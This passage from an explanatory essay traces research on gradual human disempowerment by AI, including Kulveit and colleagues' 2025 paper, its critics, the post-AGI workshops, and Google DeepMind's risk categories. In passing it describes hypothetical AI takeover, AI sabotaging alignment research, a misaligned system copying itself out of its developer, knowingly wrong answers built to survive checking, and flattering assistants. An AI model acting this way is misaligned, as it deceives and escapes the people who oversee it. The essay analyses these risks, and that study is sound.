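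The article extended the competitive argument from business to politics. Eisenpress also argued that an open-ended goal such as "increase sales" would push AI to acquire power, and compared this to how Hitler and Putin removed checks on their rule step by step. Both men wanted power, so the comparison fits a system that seeks influence better than it fits a market that nobody directs. A second comparison, with the Tecopa pupfish, is closer to the production web. People had nothing against this small fish, but they developed its hot springs for a resort, and it died out.

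Critch had become much more pessimistic since 2021, when he estimated the chance of a race to extinction at 10 per cent or more. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a post from October 2024, he gave a roughly 35 per cent chance of extinction from the initial development of AGI, and "an additional 50% chance" that people would then gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI and die out as a result. If the two figures can be added, he considered extinction about 85 per cent likely. He placed most of the gradual risk between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade.

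These numbers are Critch's personal judgement, not the result of a survey or measured trend. The process he had in mind was still essentially the production web. He responded by working on AI for healthcare, the industry he had identified as most relevant to caring for humans.

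## The 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment"

Critch's account of the production web left largely unexplained how people who lost their jobs would also lose their political and legal powers. In January 2025, Kulveit and five colleagues proposed an explanation in "Gradual Disempowerment". They argued that economies, states and cultures have mostly served people because they needed people to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas. Once AI can do these things better and more cheaply, votes and shares may give people much less power.

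The two lead authors were Jan Kulveit, of a research group at Charles University in Prague, and Raymond Douglas, of Telic Research. Their co-authors were Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, University of Toronto computer scientist David Duvenaud, and David Krueger, who had written ARCHES with Critch. Their argument does not depend on an AI system seeking power or on AI improving suddenly.

### The six claims

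The first five claims are premises, and the sixth is the conclusion:

1. Economies, states and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways: deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and without trying, because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
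4. Some of these systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. Therefore, if the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people will probably lose the power to command resources or influence events. They might even become unable to keep themselves alive, which would be an existential catastrophe.

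The argument also assumes, although this isn't on the list, that AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role and that organisations will use it to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues defend this premise in their discussion of the economy.

"Gradual Disempowerment" calls people's deliberate influence on institutions explicit alignment, and the influence they have because institutions need them implicit alignment. A boycott is explicit, because the people who join it are trying to change what a company does. A government that keeps its citizens healthy and educated so that they can pay more tax is implicitly aligned with them, whether or not they can vote. The two kinds overlap. For example, workers strike deliberately, but a strike succeeds only if the employer needs the strikers.

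Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because no one has seen a society without it. Even brutal governments have depended on people, and Kulveit and colleagues note that those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. AI could remove that limit by making governments less dependent on people.

### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the example of a cup of coffee. Someone in a rich city can reliably buy one because farmers, drivers and baristas, most of them acting out of self-interest, have built a system that supplies it. The customer can pay because she also does something useful. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people.

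Earlier machines took over particular tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. AI can increasingly do both, so workers may not have more complicated jobs to move into.

Companies have several reasons to use AI in place of people. Those that insist on human oversight will make decisions more slowly than their rivals. They can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and obey minimum wage and safety laws for human workers, but few equivalent rules apply to AI. Expecting automation can also speed it up. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer will train as translators, and companies will then have little choice but to use AI.

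People would lose wages and, with them, much of their influence as customers. They might also let AI choose what they buy. Kulveit and colleagues doubted that people could keep control by supervising AI systems, because the systems would do too much work too fast for anyone to check. They cited Christiano's 2019 scenario on this point.

### Richer people with less influence

The paper distinguishes two degrees of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy and may even get richer but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by the usual measures.

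Workers can become richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose output grows from 100 to 500 while labour's share of it falls from 60 to 20 per cent. Workers' income rises from 60 to 100, so at constant prices they can buy two-thirds more than before. But the income of the rest of the economy rises from 40 to 400, so workers go from having one and a half times as much to spend as the rest of the economy to having a quarter as much.

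This matters when something is scarce. Data centres and automated factories may bid up the price of land and energy. If the prices of what workers buy then triple, their income of 100 will buy only what 33 did at the start. They will be little more than half as well off as before, although the economy will be five times its original size.

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that labour's share of US GDP had stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Another common measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, is only about 50 per cent.

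The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not mean that labour's share has fallen by ten points. The lower figure counts only what employers pay their employees, while the higher one also includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. A shopkeeper's profit, for example, is partly pay for her time and partly a return on the money she invested in the shop, and statisticians have to estimate the split. If an economy has a total income of 100, of which employees earn 50 and self-employed people earn 10 from their work, labour's share is 50 per cent by the first measure and 60 per cent by the second. Gross domestic income and GDP also come from different data, though in principle they are equal.

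The lower figure for labour's share has declined since about 1970. "Gradual Disempowerment" forecasts a change in this direction, but the decline began decades before modern AI, so it doesn't show that AI is the cause. A fall in labour's share also doesn't show that people as a whole are losing influence, since the rest may be going to other people.

### Culture

People have always made culture and passed it on, which limits the ideas that can last. The Shakers, a Christian sect that requires celibacy, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. A belief that stops its followers from working, eating or having children tends to disappear along with them. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, they could keep such a belief in circulation even if it harmed the people who held it. Kulveit and colleagues also expected AI to compete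 with people as artists and companions.

Tom Davidson, of the research nonprofit Forethought, thought this was a great point, but he argued in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people would still control demand for culture as long as they had most of the money. Those who fell for addictive or manipulative content would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing.

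Kulveit replied that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely determines them. As an example, he said that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no money often influenced American politics on Twitter. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that made the culture. But ownership may not help much if the owners are companies competing for attention, since they already have reason to publish whatever gets the most clicks.

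### States

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. A ruler who ignores the population risks a general strike, or soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. These risks shrink if the government gets most of its revenue from AI companies and relies on automated police.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get most of their income from a natural resource such as oil. Because the money doesn't depend on what most citizens do, the government has less reason to educate or listen to them. A reader of a later post by Kulveit illustrated the same logic with an example based on *The Dictator's Handbook*, a book about how rulers stay in power. A ruler who needs skilled workers will pay for schools and roads, but one with gold mines near a port doesn't need either.

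The comparison shows a tendency with exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. But the comparison may also understate the danger. Even an oil state needs human soldiers and police, so its rulers have to keep at least some people content, while the rulers of a fully automated state would not.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud called liberal democracy a historical "aberration". He argued that it emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. If he is right, democracy could weaken without a coup. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, have them write the laws, and then ask them what the law is. They would still formally decide, but officials might come to see human judgement as a source of delay or a security risk.

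### Why one system may not rescue another

When one of these systems stops serving people, the obvious remedy is to use another to correct it. If AI takes people's jobs, the state can tax AI companies and give everyone an income. If the state neglects its citizens, a democratic culture can hold it to account. If culture becomes harmful, perhaps the government can regulate it or someone can pay for better alternatives.

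In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit compared these answers to a shell game, in which the pea is always under a different shell. Each answer is reasonable by itself but relies on another system that is also coming to need people less. Kulveit found this kind of answer especially common among specialists in one system, who often assumed that the others would keep working.

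If redistribution leaves everyone living on payments from the state, anyone who loses those payments may have nothing, like a pensioner who loses his pension and, unlike a worker who loses her savings, can't earn a living. People then depend on the state's goodwill far more than before, while the state depends on them less. The companies that pay the taxes also have the money and the motive to change the rules, and if they succeed, they will have even more money to try again.

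Davidson asked why the systems wouldn't correct each other instead, since they start out serving people fairly well. The premise that they affect each other doesn't settle this, because they could make each other better or worse. The answer has to come from the earlier premises. If AI makes people less necessary to all the systems at about the same time, none of them will be in a good position to correct the others.

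Kulveit and colleagues suggested ways to measure and slow the process, but wrote that no one had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### People whom institutions already don't need

One commenter on Kulveit's post asked why, if institutions serve people because they need them, modern economies support so many people who don't work and cost more than they contribute. This is a serious challenge to the idea of implicit alignment, since pensioners in rich countries live fairly well even though few employers need them.

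Another commenter replied that working people care about relatives who don't work, but added that societies have sometimes used eugenics or genocide against people they considered a burden, often when resources were not scarce.

This reply saves the premise but narrows it, by allowing that an institution may support people it doesn't need if they matter to people it does need. Pensioners also have votes, which protect them as long as governments respect elections. Their comfort is therefore weak evidence of how people would fare in a society where hardly anyone has economic leverage. No such society has existed, so the premise is hard to test.

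### Would obedient AI keep people in charge?

Davidson also disputed that humans would lose control because their labour was needed less. He argued that if AI systems reliably do what their owners want, the owners can stop working and still be in charge. He couldn't see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the top AI companies would lose power, since there are only dozens of these people and truthful AI advisers would warn them in time to agree on limits. Carl Shulman had made much the same argument to Critch in 2021.

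Davidson concluded that the most convincing versions of the story end with either misaligned AI taking power or a small group of people holding it. He thought everyone could conceivably lose power even if alignment was solved, but guessed that this was about ten times less likely.

In Kulveit's view, much depends on whom the AI obeys. Powerful companies and governments will probably build the most capable systems, and he expected those systems to serve the organisation rather than any person in it, even its leader. His example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Medieval kings had a large say in what their customs officers collected and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer controls the money.

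A reader pointed out that kings did not lose power so quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, its successors drove out James II, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what might happen if they refused. On this account, the monarchy's history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. The example still supports Kulveit's narrower point that a person can be formally in charge of an organisation without directing it.

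One co-author gave another reason why loyal AI might not be enough. Even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve problems that require cooperation. For example, towns in an arms race could each send a brilliant AI diplomat, and the diplomats might compete to make threats they couldn't take back. The co-author compared people to monkeys who own a valuable forest next to a human city and have honest human lawyers. Others in the city earn far more than the lawyers can, and they keep bidding for the land or taxing it until the monkeys have to sell and then spend everything on rent. The co-author was uncertain about this, and thought it depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes cleverer.

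A critic of the paper thought people would not lose control in this way, because keeping them in charge would cost so little. Feeding everyone takes about 1 per cent of world output. An AI system that serves its owners can also compete just as hard as one that serves nobody, and let the owners decide later how to use what it has gained. Christiano and Critch had disagreed about how large this cost would be. Davidson found the paper too abstract to judge. He wanted examples of competition that would push leaders into harming themselves, and some analysis of how strong the pressure would be.

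"Gradual Disempowerment" gives good reasons to expect that citizens who own little and hold no office would lose influence even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Its case that presidents and the largest shareholders would also lose influence is weaker. Rule by a few people could still be an existential catastrophe, a possibility Bostrom raised in 2002.

Davidson also tried to build the best version of the argument, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several power blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for sale. The AI systems are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who let their AI systems pursue worthless projects get ahead of their neighbours, and come to believe the projects are worthwhile. Those who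 insist on the truth use AI less and start fewer companies, so they control less and less of the economy.

This story requires AI to stay partly aligned for years, and Davidson doubted that it would. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment during that time, and they would probably solve the problem if they were aligned enough to make progress. If they were sabotaging the work instead, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. Companies might also learn how to make AI truthful but choose not to because customers don't want it. The paper's argument is most useful in this last case, since better alignment methods alone would not help.

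Davidson questioned whether handing decisions to AI is bad. If an aligned system were wiser and less selfish than people, keeping people in charge might be like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Another reader compared humanity to the aristocracy, which lost power during industrialisation while many aristocrats stayed comfortable and most other people gained. That reader thought AI systems might also deserve moral consideration, and that property law could protect people as it protects weak individuals now. A third reader asked how people could bind superintelligent machines by law, when chimpanzees could never have bound humans.

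### Owning the machines

People could lose their wages without becoming poorer. As Davidson pointed out, if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the people who own capital. If AI systems earn wages, competition may push their pay down to little more than the cost of running them, because anyone can copy them. Governments could also tax that pay at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

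In the earlier calculation, workers received 100 and the other 400 went elsewhere. If they get half of the 400 through dividends or public payments, their income rises to 300. Even at triple the prices, that buys as much as 100 did at the start, well above the original 60. Whether people end up poor therefore depends on who owns the machines and whether the owners can keep what they earn.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge discussed this hope in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025). He described a world where humanity lives as a rentier class off the output of an AI economy, contributing almost nothing to it. He thought this was possible and perhaps close to the best outcome for people, but did not expect ownership alone to secure it.

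Kulveit drew on Millidge's point that it is hard to own a share of the whole economy while technology is transforming it. Many of the companies that will matter most may not exist yet or may not sell shares to the public. In 2025, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But as a critic noted, the same rules would also keep out most AI systems, so this is better evidence that wealth will go to well-connected people than to AI.

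Duvenaud drew a comparison with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Many of them remained rich, so their history is a better example of relative than absolute disempowerment. Courts also continued to recognise their titles. A population that lives on dividends also needs the state to keep recognising its property rights, even though the state may no longer need that population.

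### Would people notice and resist?

Davidson suggested leaving much of this work until later. A coup or an AI takeover might be impossible to stop by the time anyone noticed it, but a slow loss of influence would give people time to study the problem and use AI to help solve it. They would also have a strong reason to act if everyone was losing influence.

Kulveit's general answer to people who expected future AI to solve the problem was that by the time very capable AI exists, weaker systems will already have changed the companies and governments that build it, and those institutions will decide what it is for. He also noticed that people who could follow the argument tended to turn to more familiar risks, or to details such as whether machines would ever replace masseurs. He suspected that incentives were partly responsible, since AI companies gain little from asking where their success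 might lead. He guessed that fewer than ten economists took the subject seriously.

Some readers of Kulveit's post offered a simpler explanation, that people hear a summary, find it implausible and don't have time to read more. One reader reasonably asked for detailed examples of how a state or a democracy might change over five years, and preferred Critch and Russell's stories for that reason. Even if Kulveit is right about why people avoid the argument, that is not evidence that the argument is correct.

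In August 2026, the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička published a longer critique of both "Gradual Disempowerment" and Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, titled *Why do we need social singularity?* He objected that the feedback loops they describe only ever make things worse. In his view, both works leave out social mechanisms, the recurring processes by which people interpret a technology, organise around it and change its course.

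One such mechanism is the self-fulfilling prophecy. If depositors believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Beliefs about AI can likewise affect what happens. Jedlička used the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of superhuman AI become strong enough to change how AI develops. A forecast of disempowerment might then help to prevent it by prompting such reactions.

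Jedlička also expected open conflict. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines two decades later. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička imagined "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the AI industry, facing a resistance movement of people who had lost work or independence. Emotions could strengthen either side, since some people may grow attached to AI companions while others may rebel against taking instructions from AI.

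Jedlička's other main criticism was of the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent. He expected AI to spread at different speeds and with different results, because the European Union strongly protects workers and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies. Dafoe's argument about competition is the obvious reply, since a country that holds back on AI may fall behind one that doesn't. Both men described technology as opening a door. Jedlička, following the historian Alex Roland, thought people decide whether to go through it, while Dafoe thought competition forces them through.

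Jedlička is right that resistance deserves more attention, but his examples don't show that it would succeed. He acknowledged that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Kulveit and colleagues also considered revolt, and thought AI-equipped security forces could prevent it. The government that put down the Luddites needed human soldiers. If later governments don't, people will have a much better chance of changing course early, while strikes and protests still put pressure on someone, than later.

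Jedlička did not work out when each of his mechanisms would prevail. He allowed that events might follow the gradual scenario for years before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades. His critique therefore makes the future harder to predict but does not make disempowerment much easier to rule out.

### What the paper drew on

"Gradual Disempowerment" cites Christiano's 2019 scenario, ARCHES, Critch and Russell's classification, Hendrycks on natural selection and Kasirzadeh on accumulative risk. It does not cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article or Critch's post on RAAPs, although its argument is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense and its account of the economy closely resembles Critch's production web.

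The authors may still have known those works. Krueger had recommended a primer on structural risk two years earlier, and he and Kulveit both knew the debates on LessWrong. But a reader who relied on the references would trace the idea mainly to AI alignment and existential risk researchers, and would miss the policy article that introduced the structural perspective.

Kulveit was frustrated when people treated the paper as a retelling of Christiano's story or as one more multipolar scenario. The paper shares a good deal with both, but its main addition is the account of implicit alignment, which explains why institutions served people and why legal rights might not be enough to keep them doing so.

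A shorter version appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. It was a position paper, which argues for a view and doesn't have to report an experiment. Its title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, is blunter than the original. The conference gave the paper a technical audience of the kind Critch had wanted to reach in 2021.

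## Who joined the research: the post-AGI workshops of 2025 and 2026

Very few people wrote the texts that led up to "Gradual Disempowerment". Christiano wrote his 2019 scenario alone, Zwetsloot and Dafoe belonged to the same Oxford centre, and Critch wrote alone or with one co-author. From July 2025, four of the paper's authors invited other people to workshops on society after AGI. The speaker lists for the first three workshops contain 31 different names.

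### The group in Prague

Kulveit's own research group was an early attempt to bring in other disciplines. He and Tomáš Gavenčiak introduced it in June 2022 in *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*. The group belongs to a small institute at Charles University whose other members include physicists, evolutionary biologists and anthropologists. Kulveit has a doctorate in physics and, according to his MATS profile, previously worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Dafoe wrote his 2018 agenda.

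The group started from the idea of alignment interfaces, its term for the boundaries between systems with different goals, such as a developer and an AI system, or a company and its government. Most researchers studied one interface and assumed that the others would turn out fine. Kulveit and Gavenčiak thought the problems at different interfaces probably affected each other strongly. For example, an AI system that is very good at persuading people is a problem both for its developer and for politics. They named Critch and Krueger's work on many people and many AI systems as one of the closest existing programmes.

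They also wanted a mathematical theory of how an organisation and its members influence each other. Game theory explains a lot about two companies that compete, but much less about a company that changes what its employees want while they try to change the company. Kulveit's later example of the tax authority that no longer obeys the king is a problem of this kind.

One commenter replied that the interface between developers and a single AI was far harder and more lethal than all the others. If so, most researchers should work on that one first, but it doesn't follow that the other problems need no work.

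### Vancouver, July 2025

The first workshop took place in Vancouver on 14 July 2025, alongside the ICML conference that published the short version of "Gradual Disempowerment". Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit organised it, according to an attendee's notes (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). In *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute listed 13 speakers and said it had supported the event.

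In *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2025), the organisers asked what roles people could play once AI surpassed them, and "which positive equilibria are stable, if any". An equilibrium is an arrangement that nobody involved has both the power and a reason to change. For example, a public income funded by a tax on AI companies is stable only if the companies can't get the tax abolished and the government still has a reason to pay.

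Two of the talks disagreed about whether competition can force states to neglect their citizens' welfare. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, presented joint work with Dafoe on how technology has sometimes pushed states into treating their citizens worse. The way a society is organised affects both how well its people live and how well it competes. If a new technology gives an advantage to states that neglect their citizens, other states may have to copy them or lose, even if the technology seems harmless. Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, answered with a model from evolutionary game theory. He argued that if only two states compete, there is an equilibrium in which both maintain their citizens' welfare.

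Patell's result shows that competition need not always erode welfare, but it covers only two states, so it is most relevant if the United States and China end up far ahead of everyone else. Schaeffer was unimpressed by MacInnes's argument and couldn't tell whether it was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. The general claim is indeed hard to dispute unless someone specifies how much competition is enough.

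Several speakers looked for ways to influence the outcome. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research group Transluce, proposed filling the internet with examples of AI behaving well so that later models would learn from them. Kirthana Singh Khurana, a legal scholar, argued that the problem of making corporations serve the public resembles the problem of making AI do so. Audience members suggested studying how corporations become misaligned and how people have tried to prevent it. Richard Ngo, who had criticised Part II of Christiano's scenario, expected future beings to differ enormously in power and used the parent-child relationship as a model for how they might live together.

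### "Can goodness compete?"

Joe Carlsmith, a senior research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave the first keynote. He asked whether anyone with good values can compete with rivals who care only about power. He gave a longer version in San Francisco the same month and published it as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*.

Carlsmith first asked whether human workers can compete with machines, and thought that in the long run they can't. But he separated people's labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard, the guard's work serves what the parents care about. In the same way, AI could do all the work while people decided what the work was for.

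This requires AI that pursues what people want. If such AI is slower or more expensive to build, developers who don't build it will have an advantage. Carlsmith called this extra time and expense an alignment tax, and asked what would remain of the problem if researchers eliminated the tax. He thought this question was the clearest way to state the worry that people take from "Gradual Disempowerment".

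Carlsmith thought that writers, including Alexander in his essay on Moloch, often confused the two remaining problems. One is competition that leaves everybody worse off. For example, two countries in an arms race would both gain from an agreement to shrink their arsenals and spend the money on something else. Such agreements are hard to reach, but Carlsmith was fairly optimistic about them because nobody wants the waste.

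The other problem is a rival like the "locusts" Carlsmith imagined, agents that value nothing except growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, and it would gain nothing by agreeing to a slower race. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips might agree, because it would need the galaxy for paperclips and would find burning it as wasteful as people do.

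Locusts are a counterexample to the strategy-stealing assumption, a term Carlsmith took from Christiano. The assumption is that people with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy how their rivals gain resources and then use the resources differently. But people who copied the locusts would burn the things they wanted to keep. Good values could also be a handicap in more ordinary ways, since people who hold them may refuse to lie, have fragile humans to protect, or stop to think while others rush ahead.

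The distinction helps clarify the 2021 argument between Critch and Christiano. In Critch's scenario, company boards all wanted to supervise their automated chief executives, but each gave up supervision to keep pace with the others, so they needed an agreement. Christiano replied that an aligned company can compete as hard as any other and let its owners enjoy the proceeds later. That reply depends on strategy-stealing. Critch's subculture that values efficiency above everything else is much closer to a locust.

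Carlsmith answered that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least to stop locusts from arising or becoming powerful. This might mean banning their creation, or limiting military build-up and the settlement of space. The idea frightened him because an authority strong enough to enforce these limits could become totalitarian or end discovery and growth. He also doubted that a world of locusts would be completely worthless, since locusts have to be clever enough to build spaceships, and perhaps any mind that clever is conscious.

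A member of the audience pointed out that bad values can be a handicap too. Carlsmith admitted that his argument was "a little cheat-sy", because he could choose the worst opponent from all possible values. The locust example therefore shows that good values could lose, but not that real competition would produce anything like a locust.

A reader of the transcript thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that resources in space would be easier to defend than to attack, in which case locusts couldn't take much from anyone already there. On this view, ignoring locusts would lose only about a fifth of the future's expected value. But a locust would sacrifice almost anything to arrive first, and the same defensive advantage would then protect it.

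Someone also asked why competition shouldn't reward goodness, as markets do when companies compete to give customers what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to people in proportion to their money. This also limits his comparison with the security guard, because AI can work for people's values only if somebody can pay for it or has the power to direct it.

### San Diego, December 2025

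Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025) announced the second workshop in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*. It took place in San Diego on 3 December 2025, overlapping with NeurIPS, another major machine learning conference. Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who had spoken in Vancouver, joined the organisers. Attendance was free but by invitation. The organisers asked participants to assume that AI would transform society and that people could control or align it, and then to consider what should happen next.

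The draft programme listed nine speakers. Kasirzadeh spoke on human power after AGI, and Deger Turan, a co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment", spoke on how people might slowly lose control. The economist Anton Korinek, whose 2018 work with Stiglitz was cited in "Gradual Disempowerment", gave a talk that the organisers later published as *The economics of transformative AI*.

Korinek argued that people's economic position depends on what is scarce. For most of history, land was scarce and workers were easy to replace, so landowners held the power and most people lived near subsistence. In the Industrial Revolution, people learned to increase the number of machines much faster than the number of workers. Workers became the scarce resource, and living standards in rich countries rose about twentyfold. If machines can do human jobs, labour will no longer be scarce, and competition will push a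 worker's wage down towards the cost of the machine that could replace them.

In one of Korinek's simulations, workers gain from automation at first because machines make the tasks that still need people more valuable. Once machines do about 80 per cent of all tasks, wages collapse and the returns go to the owners of capital. The threshold depends on numbers that Korinek chose for the model, so it isn't a forecast. But if the general pattern is right, rising wages would be poor evidence that people are safe. This weakens Davidson's hope that a gradual process would give people plenty of warning.

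Economists and the organisers sometimes disagreed. Kulveit complained in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that economists often assume AGI will change a few numbers but leave society's basic structure intact. Korinek's talk is at least a partial exception, since he thought that one of the discipline's basic assumptions, that production combines capital with human labour, might soon fail.

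Beren Millidge, whose essay on capital ownership appeared earlier in 2025, gave a more hopeful answer to Carlsmith's question. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, he argued that harsh competition had produced human kindness. Groups whose members help each other can beat individuals who fight alone, and feelings such as affection and anger help reward cooperation and punish cheating. Competing AI systems might develop something similar.

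Millidge wrote that the conditions for this included competitors having roughly equal power, meeting repeatedly, remembering how others behaved, and both being able to gain from a deal. He acknowledged that AI systems might not meet these conditions, for example if a few became far stronger than the rest or if separate systems could merge. Even if AI systems did meet them, people might be too weak to take part. AI systems could then treat each other decently but have little reason to treat humans the same way, so a version of human values might survive without human influence.

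### Berkeley and Rio de Janeiro, 2026

The organisers scheduled the third workshop for 23 and 24 May 2026 at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. The announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026), listed three themes: political economy, the roles AI might take in society, and cultural and moral change. On cultural and moral change, the organisers asked where AI systems would get their values and beliefs once humans were no longer the only source of ideas.

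The ten listed speakers, one of them tentative, included several of the earlier authors. Christiano's topic was "A typical, reasonably-good future", Critch's was "Schelling Goodness", and Krueger's was how to pause AGI development. Michael Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution, was to connect his field with alignment. Other topics included statecraft, military instability and the countries that might remain on the edge of an AI economy.

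A month earlier, on 26 April, P-AGI's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* took place at ICLR, a machine learning conference held in Rio de Janeiro. Its name was similar to that of the other series, but it was mainly about the future of science, including which research would remain relevant if AGI became widely available. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2026), for instance, offered advice to young investigators "in the first and last days of the Anthropocene". ICLR's page for the workshop lists six organisers, none of whom organised the other series.

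The two communities overlapped a little. Alex Tamkin, who was on the San Diego programme, and Fazl Barez, who had spoken in Vancouver, both had papers in Rio. P-AGI's *Call For Papers* had one track for technical work and another for economic, social and governance questions. Anyone could submit a short paper for anonymous review, whereas the organisers of the other series chose whom to invite.

### Did the social scientists come?

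In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for social scientists and historians to join the work on AI policy. The workshops only partly met that call. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of the Vancouver workshop listed a university affiliation for five of the 13 speakers, and a department of social science or law for only two, MacInnes and Khurana. In San Diego, four of the nine speakers on the draft programme worked for AI companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Zyphra and Midjourney. Two others, Korinek and the philosopher Kasirzadeh, came from universities. The Berkeley list gave no affiliations.

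The organisers named history among the fields they wanted, but neither list that gives affiliations includes anyone from a history department. Affiliations are only a rough guide to what participants work on, since MacInnes's talk was largely about history and Patell applied game theory to states. Still, people whose job is to study how societies change were a minority.

Of the 31 people on the three speaker lists, only Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, which prepares for the economic effects of AI, appears on more than one. Only five had written or co-written one of the main texts on the subject from 2019 to 2025: Christiano, Critch, Krueger, Kasirzadeh and Turan. So the workshops brought in many new people, but mostly for a single talk, and people who had co-written "Gradual Disempowerment" were still among the organisers.

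Few organisations specialised in gradual disempowerment. In May 2026, Jason Collins, who had come across the subject through an introductory course on AGI, published *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026), which also listed organisations that worked on the subject or at least mentioned it. He found four, two of which had links to people who wrote the 2025 paper.

### A meeting without a plan

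In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025), Duvenaud wrote that he had hoped the Vancouver workshop would make more people realise that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision out there". He worried that it would instead give the impression that experts were calmly dealing with the problem. An event openly devoted to the lack of a plan didn't seem like a good alternative to him, because he expected it to be unproductive and attract little attention.

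His worry was reasonable, because a programme with talks on sharing wealth, reforming democracy and resisting authoritarian governments can look like a solution in parts, even if nobody has shown that the parts would work together. Duvenaud had heard no especially plausible account of how human interests would survive after AGI. The best plan he knew of was still "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

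One attendee at the San Diego meeting thought it included fairly little specific discussion of economics and politics after AGI, mostly because it was nobody's job to work on these questions. Duvenaud wished he had pressed the Vancouver speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones. He thought experts speculated too little, perhaps because speculating looks amateurish, and that precise predictions would have shown outsiders how undeveloped the field was.

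## How Google DeepMind and official reports treated the category

In April 2025, three months before the Vancouver workshop, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper on how to build AGI without severe harm to humanity. The paper listed structural risks as one of four risk areas, but explained why Google DeepMind would leave them to others and concentrated on two of the remaining three.

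Google DeepMind set structural risks aside even though Allan Dafoe, who understood them, was one of the paper's 30 authors. The first author, Rohin Shah, had debated the word "structural" with Krueger in 2023.

### The four risk areas

The authors grouped risks by what could be done to prevent them:

- Misuse: a user tells an AI system to do harm that its developer did not intend, such as attacking a power grid's computers.
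- Misalignment: the AI system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. For example, it gives an answer that it knows is wrong but that will survive checking.
- Mistakes: the AI system does harm without knowing it, as when it overloads a power line because nobody told it that the line needed repair.
- Structural risks: harm comes from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

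A scenario can belong to more than one area. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy it out of the company.

Google DeepMind divides what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called accidents into misalignment and mistakes, depending on whether the AI system in some sense knew about the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk was whether changing one actor's behaviour would have prevented the harm. Google DeepMind's definition extends the test to aligning one system or adding safety controls to it.

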